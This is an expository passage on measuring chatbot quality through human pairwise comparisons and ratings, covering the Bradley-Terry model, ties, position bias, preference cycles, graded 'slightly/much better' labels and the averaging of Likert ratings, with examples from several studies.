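The same graders had rated each answer before comparing the two. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the combined comparisons still favoured one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that graders make finer distinctions when they compare answers. This evidence is weakened by how the choices were collected and combined. Each pair had three to five graders, who all had to favour one answer, and the researchers averaged the three most similar choices and rounded the result. If three graders chose at random between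 the two "slightly better" options, all three would agree 25% of the time and the pair would show a preference. With five graders choosing this way, at least three would always agree, so the pair would always show a preference. Much of the 45.5% could therefore be due to chance.

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examined 3,608 conversations between people and an Alexa chatbot. Users rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% gave a 5. Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of the conversations and agreed closely (κ = 0.83). When two users' ratings differed by one point, the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random ratings. When the ratings differed by four points, they preferred it 16% of the time. The difference between the users' and researchers' judgments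 can't be attributed to the method alone, because the users had taken part in the conversations and the researchers only judged them afterwards. The researchers could also answer "cannot tell", and Liang and colleagues dropped those pairs from their comparison data.

Experts can also disagree about comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Agreement was higher for reports on law than for reports on the arts or daily life.

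### Opponents, ties and cycles

A set of n chatbots has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten chatbots have 45. Comparing every pair of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's terms would have taken more than five million comparisons, whereas their best-worst design used 6,414 sets of four. Developers can skip some pairs and estimate the results with the Bradley-Terry model, as with A and C above, provided a chain of comparisons connects all the chatbots. Errors add up along the chain, so an indirect estimate is less certain than either of the comparisons it is based on.

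Comparisons are more informative when the two sides are closely matched. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a given side wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, so the one-sided comparison provides only about a third as much information.

Win rates can also hit a ceiling. If a developer keeps comparing new models with the same old chatbot, an improvement that raises the win rate from 95% to 98% is as large, on the scoring model's scale, as one that raises it from 50% to 72%. The developer then needs a stronger opponent, and should compare it with the old one to keep all the scores on the same scale.

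Graders may also find two outputs equally good. Forcing them to choose discourages them from avoiding hard decisions, but adds random choices when there is no real difference. A tie option adds a threshold t to the model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB − t)))

The formula for the chance that B wins is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If t is 0.5 and the outputs are equal, each wins 38% of the time and graders call a tie the rest of the time. In a study by Song and colleagues, translators called ties in 19% of Chinese-to-English pairs when choosing directly, but only 7% of pairs got equal scores when the translators marked errors in each translation separately. The researchers suggest that marking separately creates some false differences, while translators miss some subtle real ones when choosing directly.

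The order of two answers can also affect which one graders prefer. Graders in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though the second answers may have been better on average, since their ratings were also higher. Swapping the order at random keeps any effect of position from favouring one chatbot.

No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which output A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A group of graders can produce a cycle even if each grader is consistent. Suppose one grader cares most about accuracy and ranks the outputs A, B, C, another cares about clarity and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares about completeness and ranks them C, A, B. Each output then beats another by two votes to one. Cycles can also arise by chance. If a coin toss decides each comparison between three equal outputs, the results form a cycle 25% of the time.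 If cycles are much more common than noise can explain, the developer should compare the outputs separately on each criterion.

### Whether the better output is good enough

Comparisons among a set of chatbots, however many, cannot show that any of them is fit to use, because a poor output can easily beat a very poor one. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same amount to every chatbot's score changes none of the predicted win rates, so the scores only show how the chatbots compare with each other. Wolfert and Kucherenko therefore recommend ratings when absolute quality matters.

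Counting wins also hides how badly an output loses. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) points out that people may reject a system that wins most comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically. A chatbot could win 90% of comparisons about medicines and recommend a dangerous dose in the other 10%.

A developer can give comparisons an absolute meaning by having graders compare each output with an answer that experts consider barely acceptable. An output that beats this answer passes, and the grader can see the standard instead of remembering it. This requires a borderline answer for every question, so adding a pass/fail grade to each comparison may take less work.

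### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Many developers ask graders how strongly they prefer one output over another, usually with options such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". These options are also categories, and they divide up the difference between the two outputs. If "better" covers differences of 1 to 2 points, differences of 1.1 and 1.9 points get the same label. Graders may also disagree about how large a slight difference is.

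Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model the labels with thresholds. If d is the difference in scores and t(k) the upper threshold of level k, the chance of that level is

1 / (1 + exp(d − t(k))) − 1 / (1 + exp(d − t(k−1)))

If A leads B by 0.85, as in the example with a 70% win rate, and the thresholds are at 0, 1 and 2, graders call A "slightly better" 24% of the time, "better" 22% and "much better" 24%. They prefer B the other 30% of the time. One grader's label is therefore weak evidence of the size of the difference.

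Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model to learn these thresholds from the *HelpSteer2* comparisons, which have seven levels once the averaged ties are included. On new pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Always predicting a tie would have scored roughly 22% and 55%, based on how common each level is in the data. Even when the researchers moved all of the labels by one level, the model's benchmark results hardly changed, because the learned thresholds could move with them.

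Khorasani and colleagues tested whether graders' labels are more dependable when they record a stronger preference. They set aside one grader's choice at a time from the *HelpSteer3* comparisons and kept the cases in which the other graders all favoured the same answer. The remaining grader agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak, and always when it was medium or strong. The labels therefore carry information, but they note that this doesn't mean the levels are evenly spaced.

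Knowing how strongly graders prefer a response does not always help in training. Wang and colleagues raised their reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 by giving more weight to pairs with stronger preferences. Another method, which required a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences, left it at 91.5. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons in which four people judged each pair and called their preference slight or clear. Using these labels improved the benchmark score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant, whereas using the level of agreement among the four people improved it by 3.0. A developer who can afford several graders per pair may learn more about the strength of a preference by counting their votes than by asking each how strongly they feel.

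### Can ratings be averaged?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that mean ratings can misrepresent which system graders prefer, partly because the steps between labels are uneven. Rounding can also reverse a preference. Suppose every story by system X has a quality of 3.4, while half of Y's have 2.6 and half have 3.6. X has the higher average quality, 3.4 to 3.1. But a grader who judges quality without error but rounds to the nearest whole number gives X only 3s and Y equal numbers of 3s and 4s, so Y gets the higher mean rating, 3.5 to 3.0.

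This reversal depends on graders being unrealistically consistent. With noise of 0.7, the mean grades return to about 3.4 and 3.1. But noise doesn't correct uneven steps or differences in how much of the scale graders use. If two graders prefer X by one point and a third prefers Y by three, Y gets the higher mean. That is reasonable if the third grader noticed a serious fault in X, but not if this grader just uses more of the scale.

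To test their objection, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowd workers read stories by four GPT-3 models of increasing size (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and by people. Each worker read five stories from each source and rated them from 1 to 5. The workers also estimated the chance that one source was a better writer than another. The researchers expected workers to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human stories to ada's, and to like the human stories and davinci's equally. The estimates matched all five expectations, but the ratings matched only two.

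| Comparison | Mean estimated chance that the first writes better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| babbage and ada | 69% | 0.64 |
| curie and babbage | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | 58% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| human and davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |
| human and ada | 58% | 0.82 |

The mean ratings put the four models in the expected order. Two of the differences were not statistically significant, which is a less serious failure than a reversed preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the tests had ample power to detect differences of the observed size, but with that much power, those two differences would have been significant. The expectation that workers would like davinci's stories and the human ones equally is also doubtful, because it comes from an earlier, different experiment in which people couldn't tell such texts apart.

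The direct estimates are not fully consistent either. If the human stories are at least as good as davinci's, and each model is better than the next smaller one, people should prefer the human stories to ada's by a wide margin. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 86% based on the first four estimates, but the workers estimated 58%, which is even lower than the 69% for babbage over ada. Averaged estimates need not follow that formula exactly, but a gap this large suggests that a single score per writer doesn't describe the estimates well.

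The experiment supports direct comparison as a more sensitive method for these stories, but it doesn't show that averaging ratings gives the wrong order. To check whether a few graders with widely spread ratings decided a result, a developer can count how many graders gave each system the higher mean. With 90 graders, no ties and no real difference between the systems, each system would usually get the higher mean from between 36 and 54 graders.
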